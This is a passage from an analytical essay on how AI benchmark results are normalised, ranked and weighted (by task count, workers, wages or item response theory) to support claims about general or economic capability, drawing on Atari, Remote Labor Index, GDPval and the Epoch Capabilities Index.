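Atari games have a long record of results that shows how much these choices matter. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned dozens of the games into a test for general-purpose agents and proposed rescaling each game's scores before averaging them. After 2015 most researchers set 0% at random play and 100% at the human scores that Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind had reported.

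Papers even describe those human scores differently. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which still uses them, attributes them to a professional, while *Atari-5* labels them "average human". Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) call them a beginner's in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*

Rainbow, an agent from 2017, had a median score of 200% and a mean of 800% by this standard. The mean is much higher because a few games produce enormous percentages. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, random play scores −18.55 and the human player −16.4. Only 2.15 points separate the two, so an agent that ties the game at 0 gets 863%.

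Toromanoff and colleagues then replaced the usual human scores with world records, which exist for 58 of the games they used. Rainbow's median fell to 4.2% and its mean to 24.1%, and Rainbow beat the record in two games. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Rainbow, since people set the records over several hours while it had to stop after 30 minutes. But the time limit doesn't explain most of the gap. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, it beat one record with the limit and three without it, and its median was still only 2.83%.

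Agents also kept failing at the same few games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that DeepMind's earlier agents MuZero and R2D2 beat the usual human score on 51 and 52 of the 57 standard games, respectively, but often learned almost nothing on the rest. The paper presented the first agent to beat that score on all 57. The last games where agents fell short included *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first reward, and *Skiing*, where the penalty for a missed gate comes only at the end.

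MuZero nevertheless had a higher mean and median than Agent57. Agent57 did much better at the 5th percentile, which reflects an agent's worst games, scoring 116.67% to MuZero's 0.03%. In their announcement, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues illustrated the problem with two imaginary agents and 20 tasks. One agent scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on eight, for a mean of 240% and a median of 200%. The other scores 150% on every task. The first has the higher mean and median, but the second reaches human level on eight more tasks.

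| Standard for "human level" | When agents met it |
|---|---|
| Mean or median above the usual human score | 2017 at the latest (Rainbow) |
| Above the usual human score on about 90% of the games | 2019 at the latest (R2D2, MuZero) |
| Above the usual human score on all 57 games | March 2020 (Agent57) |
| Median above the world record | not met by Rainbow in the 2019 tests |

The median isn't distorted by huge scores, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) warns that developers can raise it by tuning an agent on the games near the middle. The review also describes a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100%. With that cap, the two imaginary agents get means of 60% and 100%, which reverses their order. Another option is the curve in *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which plots the share of games on which an agent exceeds each possible score. Readers can then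 apply whatever standard they prefer, though each game still counts equally.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

Some leaderboards combine systems' rankings on each task instead of their scores, because rankings have no units. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, gives a system one point for every rival it beats on a task and adds up the points across tasks. Mean win rate is the share of rivals a system beats, averaged over the tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that the two methods produce the same order when there are no ties.

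There are many other voting rules, and the choice can determine whether machines seem to have overtaken people. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied several of them to the leaderboards of GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. On GLUE, the human baseline ranked 15th by mean score but second under a rule that counts only first places, because people were still the best at several tasks. The same rule put people first on SuperGLUE.

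The main drawback of mean win rate is that adding a system can change the order of two systems already on the list. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which three original systems, here called J, K and L, are joined by a fourth, M.

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after M joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | J, K, L | J, K, M, L |
| 3 | K, L, J | K, M, L, J |
| 2 | L, J, K | L, J, K, M |

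Before M joins, J and K tie with 10 wins each, and L has 7. M then loses to K on all nine tasks but to J on only six. K moves ahead of J, 19 wins to 16, although no task has changed its order of J and K. (Zhang and Hardt count 17 wins for J, apparently a slip, but the order is the same.)

A majority vote on each pair avoids this, since M has no effect on how J compares with K. But on the same nine tasks, J beats K by 6 to 3, K beats L by 7 to 2, and L beats J by 5 to 4, so there is no overall winner.

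The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can meet four conditions we would want it to meet, if there are at least three systems and two tasks and each task may rank the systems in any order. The rule should always produce a consistent overall ranking. If every task ranks system J above system K, the rule should too. No single task should decide every comparison regardless of the others. The order of J and K should depend only on how the tasks rank those two.

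The theorem doesn't apply to averages of raw scores, because they use more information than rankings contain. Adding a new system doesn't change J's average or K's. But averages need a common unit, and if min-max rescaling or standard scores provide it, a new system can again change the order of J and K.

### How stable the rankings are

Zhang and Hardt measured the problem on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. For each benchmark, they calculated how much the ranking of systems varies from task to task, which they call diversity, and how far the overall ranking can move after a change that shouldn't matter. The more diverse benchmarks were less stable.

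For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between systems on that task without changing their expected order, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. They searched for the combination of these changes that most disrupted the ranking, allowing as little as 1% of a task's answers to remain intact. This reversed the order of 54% of pairs of systems on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks rank systems very differently, and 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank them alike. Across the seven benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96.

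Few people would defend weights that differ by a factor of 100, so these figures are worst cases. The direction of the effect still follows from how weighted averages work, because weights matter more when systems have different strengths. Systems probably will have different strengths on any set of tasks broad enough to support a claim of generality, so the choice of weights will probably matter there too.

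For the win-rate benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the systems and added whichever of the others would most change the order of that top fifth. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, but on more than half of the benchmarks some system moved at least half the length of the list.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the rankings follow a pattern. In one such case, the systems can be arranged in a line, for example from small to large, so that each criterion ranks one system highest and the others lower the further they are from it. With an odd number of criteria, majority voting then satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions.

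They tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, treating measures of accuracy and efficiency as the voters. The pattern held in every subject for 99% of the combinations of models and measures that used only accuracy, but for 33% of those that included speed or length of output. So the escape works best when the criteria nearly agree, which is when the choice of rule matters least. Most combinations also contained only three to five models, and those with more models fit the pattern less often.

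One practical advantage of mean win rate is that it is harder for developers to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks' test questions a developer would have to train each model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard, and reported the median.

| Tasks needed to reach the top | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
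| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A mean is easy to rig because large gains on a few tasks can be enough to catch up with a higher-scoring model. A model that is 16 points behind on average over 57 subjects needs 912 more points in total, and gaining 60 points in each of 16 subjects would cover that. Under mean win rate, a large gain on a task counts only for the number of rivals the model overtakes on that task.

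The calculation makes cheating easier by assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score and doesn't lower scores on other tasks. The advantage of mean win rate is also less clear for models already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under mean win rate, compared with 0.98% under the mean and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

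HELM, a set of language-model tests from Stanford University, first used mean win rate because its tests had different metrics. According to Gordienko and colleagues, its 2025 version switched to mean scores because win rates depended on which models were in the comparison and were sensitive to tiny differences in score.

### Why a ranking can't show that a threshold has been passed

Ranks also don't show how well a system does, which a verdict of general capability requires. If every AI's pass rates in the invented economy fell by half, all the rankings would stay the same, but the labour-share index would fall from 44% to 22%. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues more generally that a report of test results has to keep whatever detail is needed to support later claims. To support a claim about a threshold, the report has to include the scores along with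 the ranks.

Adding people to the ranking helps show whether an AI has reached human level only if their results are kept separate from those of other AIs. Suppose an AI beats nine other AIs on every task and loses to a person on every task. Its mean win rate is 90%, yet it hasn't reached that person's level on any task. A definition based on percentiles of skilled adults, like that of Morris and colleagues, avoids this problem because it ranks the AI only against people. An evaluator can then count the tasks on which the AI passes the chosen percentile, but adding up those passes still requires a weight for each task.

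## Weighting by task count, by workers or by wages

Once the scores share a unit, someone still has to decide how much each kind of work counts. An evaluator can go by the number of tasks, kinds of work, workers, hours or dollars, and each choice answers a different question. The differences are easiest to see in how much weight one worker gets. In the invented economy, the weights per worker are:

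| Weight of one worker (%) | By task count | Groups equal | By labour share | By wage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Office administration | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Management and law | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Care and teaching | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Trades and transport | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Only labour-share weights count every worker equally. Weighting by task count gives a software worker ten times the weight of a driver, possibly without anyone intending it. Weighting by wage share gives the software worker 3.6 times the driver's weight, which is the ratio of their salaries.

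### Counting kinds of work

Task-count weights and equal weights across domains both measure how many different things an AI can do. They suit claims about the breadth of an AI's cognitive abilities, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Whether a system has a good memory doesn't depend on how many archivists a country employs or what they earn, so an assessment of its memory shouldn't change if those numbers do.

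Another argument for equal weights is statistical. Every test result contains some luck, and if all the results are equally noisy and independent, an average with equal weights has the smallest margin of error. An index that puts half its weight on one of a hundred tasks depends heavily on luck in that one result.

But weighting every occupation equally ignores how many people work in each, so one with a few hundred workers counts as much as one with several million. An AI could then get a high index by mastering many rare specialisms while failing at the jobs that employ most people. That would be an impressive kind of generality, but the AI still couldn't do most work.

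### Counting workers or hours

Labour-share weights count everyone's job equally, whatever it pays, so they show how much of people's work an AI could do. A government that wants to know how many people may need retraining should use these weights, and so should anyone making a claim about most people's working lives.

Weighting by number of workers counts someone who works ten hours a week the same as someone who works fifty. Weighting by total hours worked corrects this. If software workers, managers and lawyers in the invented economy work 45 hours a week, trades and transport workers 40, and everyone else 30, the index falls only slightly, from 44.0% to 43.4%.

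Hours matter more within an occupation. The same person does all the tasks, so counting workers can't show how much weight each task should get, and an AI may be able to do only the quick ones. Good data on the hours spent on each task are scarce. O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes them.

Time also measures what goes into work rather than what it produces. An hour of retyping forms counts as much as an hour of diagnosing patients, and a badly organised office gets more weight than an efficient one that handles the same number of forms.

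### Counting pay

Wage-share weights measure the share of total wages that employers pay for work an AI could do. The case for them comes from textbook economics. If a firm keeps hiring until another hour of work would add no more than it costs, the wage is roughly what the last hour is worth to the firm. Adding up wages then gives the value of different kinds of work, just as adding up prices gives the value of apples and haircuts. These are the right weights for an investor estimating how much payroll AI could replace.

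Actual wages also reflect bargaining power, licensing rules and discrimination. Even in a perfectly competitive labour market, they measure the value of one more hour of work, not the value of the whole occupation. A city can hire one more refuse collector at a modest wage, but it would pay a very large sum to avoid losing all of them.

Weighting by wages is also difficult because employers mostly pay for jobs, not tasks. To divide a job's pay among its tasks, an evaluator usually has to assume that every hour of the job is worth the same. An hour of a surgeon's paperwork then counts as much as an hour of surgery, and several times as much as an hour of identical paperwork done by a clerk. As a result, an AI that can do only paperwork will look more valuable in a hospital where surgeons do their own paperwork than in one where clerks do it.

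### Rich households and well-paid workers

Economists have long faced the same choice when measuring inflation. A consumer price index usually weights each good by its share of all household spending. In *Whose Cost of Living?* (1959), S. J. Prais pointed out that such an index averages households' inflation rates, weighting each household by what it spends. Rich households therefore count for more than poor ones. Economists now call such an index "plutocratic", and one that counts every household equally "democratic".

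Suppose one household spends $90,000 a year, 10% of it on food, and another spends $10,000, half of it on food. Food prices rise 10% and other prices stay the same. The first household's cost of living rises 1% and the second's rises 5%. The democratic index rises 3%, the average of the two. The plutocratic index rises 1.4%, because food is $14,000 of the $100,000 the two households spend together.

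The spending-weighted index is right for working out how much of a rise in national spending is due to prices, while the household-weighted index is better for measuring how the cost of living has changed for people on average. Angus Deaton estimated in *Getting Prices Right* (1998) that the household whose budget best matched the US index was at about the 75th percentile of spending.

In practice, the two kinds of index have often been close. *The Plutocratic Gap in the CPI* (Izquierdo, Ley and Ruiz-Castillo, 2003) found an average gap of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year in Spain in the 1990s. The gap is small when most prices rise at similar rates, because it then matters little whose basket the index follows.

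Wage-share weights are plutocratic in the same sense, since each worker counts in proportion to pay, and labour-share weights are democratic. The gap between the two capability indexes is

wage-share index − labour-share index = Σ ℓᵢ × (payᵢ / average pay − 1) × sᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the labour-share weight of group i and sᵢ is the AI's score. The gap is positive when the AI tends to do better at well-paid work. In the invented economy, average pay is $70,000. Software adds about 14 points to the gap, office administration takes away 9 and the other three groups together add about 2, for a total of about 7.

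That is far larger than the gap in Spanish inflation, mainly because the AI's scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, while most prices rise by amounts within a few percentage points of each other. So although price statisticians can often ignore the distinction, their experience is a poor guide here.

### Work that nobody pays for

Wage-share weights give zero weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, nursing a relative and cooking at home. The International Labour Organization (2018), in *Care Work and Care Jobs for the Future of Decent Work*, used surveys from 64 countries to estimate that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and housework a day, equivalent to 2 billion people working eight hours each. Valued at the minimum wage, this work would come to 9% of world output.

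Labour-share weights usually leave out unpaid work too, because employment statistics count people with jobs. But an evaluator who weights by hours can include it without making up a price for it. Suppose the invented economy also has unpaid work equal to that of 40 full-time workers, and the AI can do a tenth of it.

| How unpaid work counts | Capability index (%) |
|---|---|
| Wage shares, unpaid work at zero | 50.9 |
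| Wage shares, unpaid work at a carer's wage ($50,000) | 41.8 |
| Wage shares, unpaid work at average pay ($70,000) | 39.2 |
| Labour shares, unpaid work left out | 44.0 |
| Labour shares, unpaid work included | 34.3 |

The AI passes a threshold of one half only if unpaid work is valued at zero. The two invented wages correspond to the usual ways of pricing such work, which are the cost of hiring somebody to do it and the amount the person doing it could have earned in the same time. Under the second method, an hour of washing up is worth more if a lawyer does it than if a lower-paid worker does.

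A claim about payrolls can reasonably leave out unpaid work, but it is less clear whether a claim about "economically valuable work" can, because a family that looks after a grandparent at home does work that a care home would charge for.

### Counts and dollars in the Remote Labor Index

Real benchmarks rarely include prices, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does. Its 240 projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analyses, come from samples of past work, some bought from freelancers and others collected online. Each includes a client's brief, the files needed, the professional's finished work, and the time and price the professional reported. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge that the client would.

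The projects were worth $143,991 in total. The median price was $200, but a few projects cost more than $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues give the mean as $632.60, although dividing the total by 240 gives $600. The results from October 2025 look different by count and by value:

| Agent | Projects completed | Share of projects (%) | Dollars earned | Share of dollars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5 | 1,720 | 1.2 |
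| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1 | 1,280 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1 | 858 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7 | 1,180 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3 | 520 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8 | 210 | 0.1 |

(The numbers of projects follow from the published rates, which fit a total of 240.)

Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but earned less money. A difference of one project is too small to conclude much about either model. Grok 4's earnings of $858 also exactly match what GPT-5 earned in a second test setup, where it completed only two projects. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

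Manus completed six projects, which were 2.5% of the total but earned only 1.2% of the money. Six projects are too few to show that AI was worse at expensive ones. A handful of expensive projects make the mean project value three times the median, so six projects picked at random would usually average less than the mean. Manus's six averaged $287, above the median. Completing one more project, worth $10,000, would have raised its share of projects by 0.4 percentage points and its share of the money by 6.9 points.

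This is a general drawback of weighting by price. If the prices roughly follow a lognormal distribution (many small values and a long tail of large ones, as is common for prices), a mean three times the median makes 240 projects weighted by price about as informative as 27 weighted equally. The margin of error is then about three times as wide as it would be if all 240 were weighted equally. Weighting by hours widens it less, since the mean of 28.9 hours is only two and a half times the median of 11.5.

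Scores have since risen a long way. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists GPT-5.5 at 6.25%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.33% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.80%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports the latest result, 41.3% (99 projects) for that model at high effort. Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

Part of the rise may come from better test conditions. The original agents could spend up to $30 on a project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 could spend up to $150, and a second agent criticised its work before it was handed in.

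These later results are all shares of projects. Scale Labs still defines a dollar measure but ranks the models by automation rate alone, and Anthropic likewise reports only the rate. The published totals are consistent with a wide range of dollar shares. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so if Fable 5.2 completed the 99 cheapest, it earned at most $19,800, or 13.8% of the total. If it completed the 99 most expensive, it earned at least 68.7%. (The cheaper half is worth at most $24,000, which leaves at least $119,991 for the other 120 projects, and the top 99 of those must account for at least 99/120 of that amount.) Fable 5.2 completed fewer than half of the projects, but these figures don't show whether those projects made up more than half of the total value.

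The truth is probably far from either extreme. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, like transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours. If the same is true of Fable 5.2, weighting by hours would leave its success rate roughly unchanged or raise it a little. Weighting by dollars might have a similar effect if longer projects cost more, but that is a guess until someone publishes the figures.

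Weighting cannot add work that the collection excludes. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and the final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance platform they used. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined this benchmark and two others for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expected progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but thought the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

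### When the expensive tasks are the easier ones

Weighting by dollars can also raise an AI's result. SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI published in February 2025, uses freelance software jobs from Upwork that paid $1 million in total. In some tasks the AI has to write the code. In others it acts as a manager, choosing the best of several freelancers' proposals for a job. The best model at the time was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on the public part of the benchmark its results were:

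| | Tasks | Total value | Share of tasks passed (%) | Share of dollars earned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 237 | $236,300 | 26.2 | about 25 |
| Choosing proposals | 265 | $264,500 | 44.9 | about 57 |
| Both | 502 | $500,800 | 36.1 | 41.5 |

The weighting hardly matters for writing code. Nearly all of the difference comes from the management tasks, where the model did better on higher-priced tasks than on lower-priced ones.

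It isn't obvious what those dollars measure, though. Each management task is priced at what the client paid a freelancer to write the code, but a manager who spends twenty minutes choosing a proposal wouldn't normally earn the programmer's whole fee. Pricing these tasks lower would reduce their weight and bring the total closer to the 25% for writing code.

Clients sometimes raised the price of a coding job that no freelancer had managed to solve. The increase partly reflects how hard the job was for people, so a dollar-weighted score reflects difficulty as well as usefulness to the client. That could be an advantage in a test of ability, but it makes the total harder to interpret as a share of the economy's work.

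### Using wages to choose the occupations

GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), instead uses wages to choose occupations. They started with nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US output. Among the occupations in each sector that consist mostly of digital work, they chose up to five with the largest total pay. This gave 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers and concierges.

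Wages have no further influence on the headline result, because all 220 tasks in the public set count the same and each occupation has five. The United States has dozens of times as many software developers as concierges and pays them more than twice as much, but each occupation makes up 1/44 of the score. Concierges were included because they have one of the larger payrolls among the property sector's digital occupations, and they might not have been if the researchers had ranked all occupations together.

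Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original tests, as good as a professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. This is close enough to half that weighting the same results by pay or by number of workers could have changed the verdict.

Choosing groups by payroll and then weighting them equally can produce an index unlike any of the usual ones. In the invented economy, keeping only the two groups with the largest payrolls, software and management, gives an equal-weight index of 65.0%. Keeping the top four lowers it to 42.5% and leaves out only office administration, which has the smallest payroll but the most workers.

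An evaluator who wants GDPval to support a claim about wages could weight each occupation's result by its total pay. The claim would then cover pay in GDPval's 44 occupations, not the whole economy. But with only five tasks per occupation, the total would depend on the few results from the occupations with the largest payrolls. Expensive freelance projects create the same problem.

### Weights within a profession

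Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, avoids comparing professions by publishing a separate index for each of six fields. According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks, drawing on a classification of work activities like O*NET's. Three of the six are:

| Weight (%) | Legal | Strategy and operations | Healthcare and medical |
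|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Long office tasks using several tools | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Workflows across business software | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| Reasoning | 15 | none | 10 |
| Not making things up | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Handling long documents | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The differences are large enough to matter. Suppose a model scores 30 on workflows across business software and 70 on everything else. Its legal index is then 68 and its operations index 56. With a threshold of 60, it is good enough for law but not for operations, which seems a reasonable result.

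Weighting capabilities by frequency is similar to counting tasks. It doesn't account for how long each use lasts or how much depends on it. A lawyer may need to recall a rule many times a day and read a thousand-page contract only once a month, but the contract could take more time. An invented court case could ruin a client's appeal even if such errors are rare.

The weights are also all multiples of five percentage points, so they can only roughly reflect the frequencies. In the legal index, the scores for knowledge and for not making things up both come from the same benchmark, AA-Omniscience, which therefore supplies 45% of the total. A peculiarity of that benchmark could affect a model's legal score more than all its reasoning and long-document results.

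Someone who wants to say that an AI can do most professional work would still have to combine the six indexes and choose whether to weight them by workers or by wages, a choice that keeping the indexes separate avoids.

### Employment weights in 91 countries

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) shows that the effect of counting workers instead of tasks varies from country to country. The study used a language model to assess each of 18,797 O*NET tasks in each of 124 countries. A task counts as exposed if existing technology could take over a meaningful part of it in an ordinary workplace in that country, at acceptable quality and cost. The technology includes robots and ordinary software as well as AI, so the exposure figures are not capability indexes for any AI system, but the weighting problem is the same.

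For 91 of the countries, Garg and colleagues calculated the exposed share of work in two ways. One weights broad groups of occupations by the tasks linked to them, and the other by how many people in the country work in them. The changes were largest in countries like these:

| Exposed share of work (%) | By linked tasks | By workers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 60 | 64 |
| South Korea | 60 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 59 |
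| Rwanda | 30 | 22 |
| Benin | 25 | 16 |
| Mozambique | 19 | 11 |

Counting workers raises the figure in these rich countries and lowers it in the poor ones. This is probably because the task list describes the American economy, which has plenty of office work, while many more people in poor countries farm. In low-income countries, 56% of general office clerks' work is exposed, compared with 6% for farm and forestry labourers.

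Garg and colleagues list the twelve countries whose figures move most in either direction, and none crosses one half. But Mozambique's figure falls by about two fifths, which would matter to anyone planning for automation there. The employment data group occupations into only about nine broad categories. More detailed data could show larger changes, because a country may have unusually many workers in the most or least exposed jobs within a category.

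For the rich countries, uncertainty about the scores is probably a bigger problem than the weights. When a second language model labelled the tasks without reference to any country, its labels for whether a task was exposed matched the first model's in 75.1% of cases. Its threshold for exposure was also somewhat lower, so relabelling could easily move a country's total by more than Japan's four points.

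An evaluator who counts workers must also decide how to group them. Garg and colleagues compared women's and men's exposure to technology that mainly replaces workers instead of helping them. In high-income countries, women's exposure was on average 2.1 percentage points higher than men's when the researchers grouped workers by occupation, but 2.6 points lower when they grouped workers by industry. A bookkeeper at a car factory is grouped with other clerks in the first calculation and with other car industry workers in the second. The samples differ slightly (32 countries in one and 31 in the other), but that is unlikely to explain a reversal of this size.

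Pay matters again in a worldwide total, because wages differ more between countries than within most of them. Suppose the world consisted of Japan and Mozambique, with equal numbers of workers, and Japanese workers earned ten times as much. Using the worker-weighted figures for each country, 37.5% of the world's work would be exposed if every worker counted equally, and 59.2% if each counted in proportion to pay. Under pay weighting, most of the world's work would count as exposed, almost entirely because of Japan.

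## Deriving weights from the pattern of scores

Weighting by tasks, workers or pay needs a reason from outside the test results, and people can disagree about that reason. Some researchers instead estimate the weights from the results, an idea that comes from intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single general factor.

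AI benchmarks show the same pattern. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve of them and found that scores on every pair tended to rise together, with an average correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement). If one general ability lies behind this, researchers can use a statistical method to look for the combination of scores that best measures it, without having to decide how much a nurse's work should count relative to a programmer's.

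### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores on which systems differ most. The evaluator first converts each benchmark's results to standard scores, zᵢ, and puts the correlations between all pairs of benchmarks in a table, R. The method then finds the weights vᵢ, with squares that sum to one, for which v₁z₁ + … + vₙzₙ has the largest variance. They satisfy

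Rv = λv

where λ is the variance of the combined score, and λ/n is its share of the total variance across n benchmarks. The equation means that a benchmark gets a high weight if it correlates strongly with other benchmarks that have high weights.

Suppose in the invented economy, rival AIs' scores in the first four kinds of work correlate at 0.8 with one another, but only at 0.3 with their scores in trades and transport. The largest λ is 3.54, so the combined score accounts for 3.54/5, or 71%, of the variance. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 22.4% for each of the first four groups and 10.6% for trades and transport. Applying these weights to the AI's pass rates gives an index of 52.5%, compared with 48.0% when the groups count equally.

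The AI now passes a threshold of one half because skill at driving and building does not predict skill at office work well. How well it predicts office skill is unrelated to how much driving and building the economy needs.

Factor analysis, a related method, splits each benchmark's variance into a part shared with the others, through one or more common factors, and a part specific to that benchmark. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly it reflects a factor. With one factor, the best weights for estimating it are proportional to the loading divided by the specific variance. A benchmark with a loading of 0.9 has a specific variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and one with a loading of 0.6 has 0.64, so the first gets about five times the weight of the second.

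### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. In its two-parameter logistic model, the probability that an AI with ability θ passes item i is

Pᵢ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

The difficulty bᵢ is the ability at which the AI has an even chance of passing. The slope aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. Let xᵢ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the items' difficulties and slopes are known, and passes are independent once ability is fixed, the logarithm of the probability of a whole set of answers is

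θ Σ aᵢxᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢxᵢ − Σ ln(1 + e^(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

The ability estimate is the θ that maximizes this expression. The second term doesn't change with θ, and the third doesn't depend on the answers, so the answers affect the estimate only through Σ aᵢxᵢ, a sum weighted by the slopes.

For example, if a test has one item with a slope of 2 and two items with slopes of 1, an AI that passes only the first gets the same ability estimate as one that passes only the other two, because the slopes of the passed items add up to 2 in both cases. This is true even if the first item is the easiest. Difficulty determines which ability a given sum corresponds to, but it doesn't change an item's weight when every AI takes the same test. Difficulty does matter when AIs take different tests, since half marks on a hard exam indicate more ability than half marks on an easy one.

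### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

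Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. In 2026 it moved to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The published figure is the average of a range of plausible values. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

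WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. As a result, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Because ECI uses percentages instead of single passes and failures, the weighted-sum result holds only roughly, and noisier benchmarks count for less. If the two are equally noisy, the slopes make a percentage point on ARC-AGI count about 2.6 times as much as one on WeirdML, without anyone having chosen that ratio.

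People still choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also needs scores between 0 and 1, which rules out ratings from head-to-head contests. It combines its own test runs with results from independent leaderboards and from developers, who may report only favorable results. A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to qualify.

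Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November 2026 with a score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had shared first place, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Small leads mean little, both because progress is fast and because the scores are uncertain. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so two points are about seven weeks of progress, and the 90% interval for one older model, o3, is about three points wide.

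A model's score can also change after its release, because the index calculates all scores together and each new result can shift them. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September and 166 in October. Later in November, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page about an older model, gave the index's highest score as 173 instead of 174.

Epoch acknowledges other limits. Developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its field. An ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other ECI values, so no score on the scale corresponds to "can do most work". An evaluator could use the curves to convert an ECI into expected scores on each benchmark, but would then have to weight those scores to draw any conclusion about work as a whole.

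### The same order, different distances

Epoch treats its scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Anyone who uses the index for more than ranking needs those distances to be reliable.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses the ECI to measure how far academic studies of AI trail the best models available. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the best model tested and the leading public model at the time was 10.45 ECI points, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. Among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and whose models had ECI scores, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

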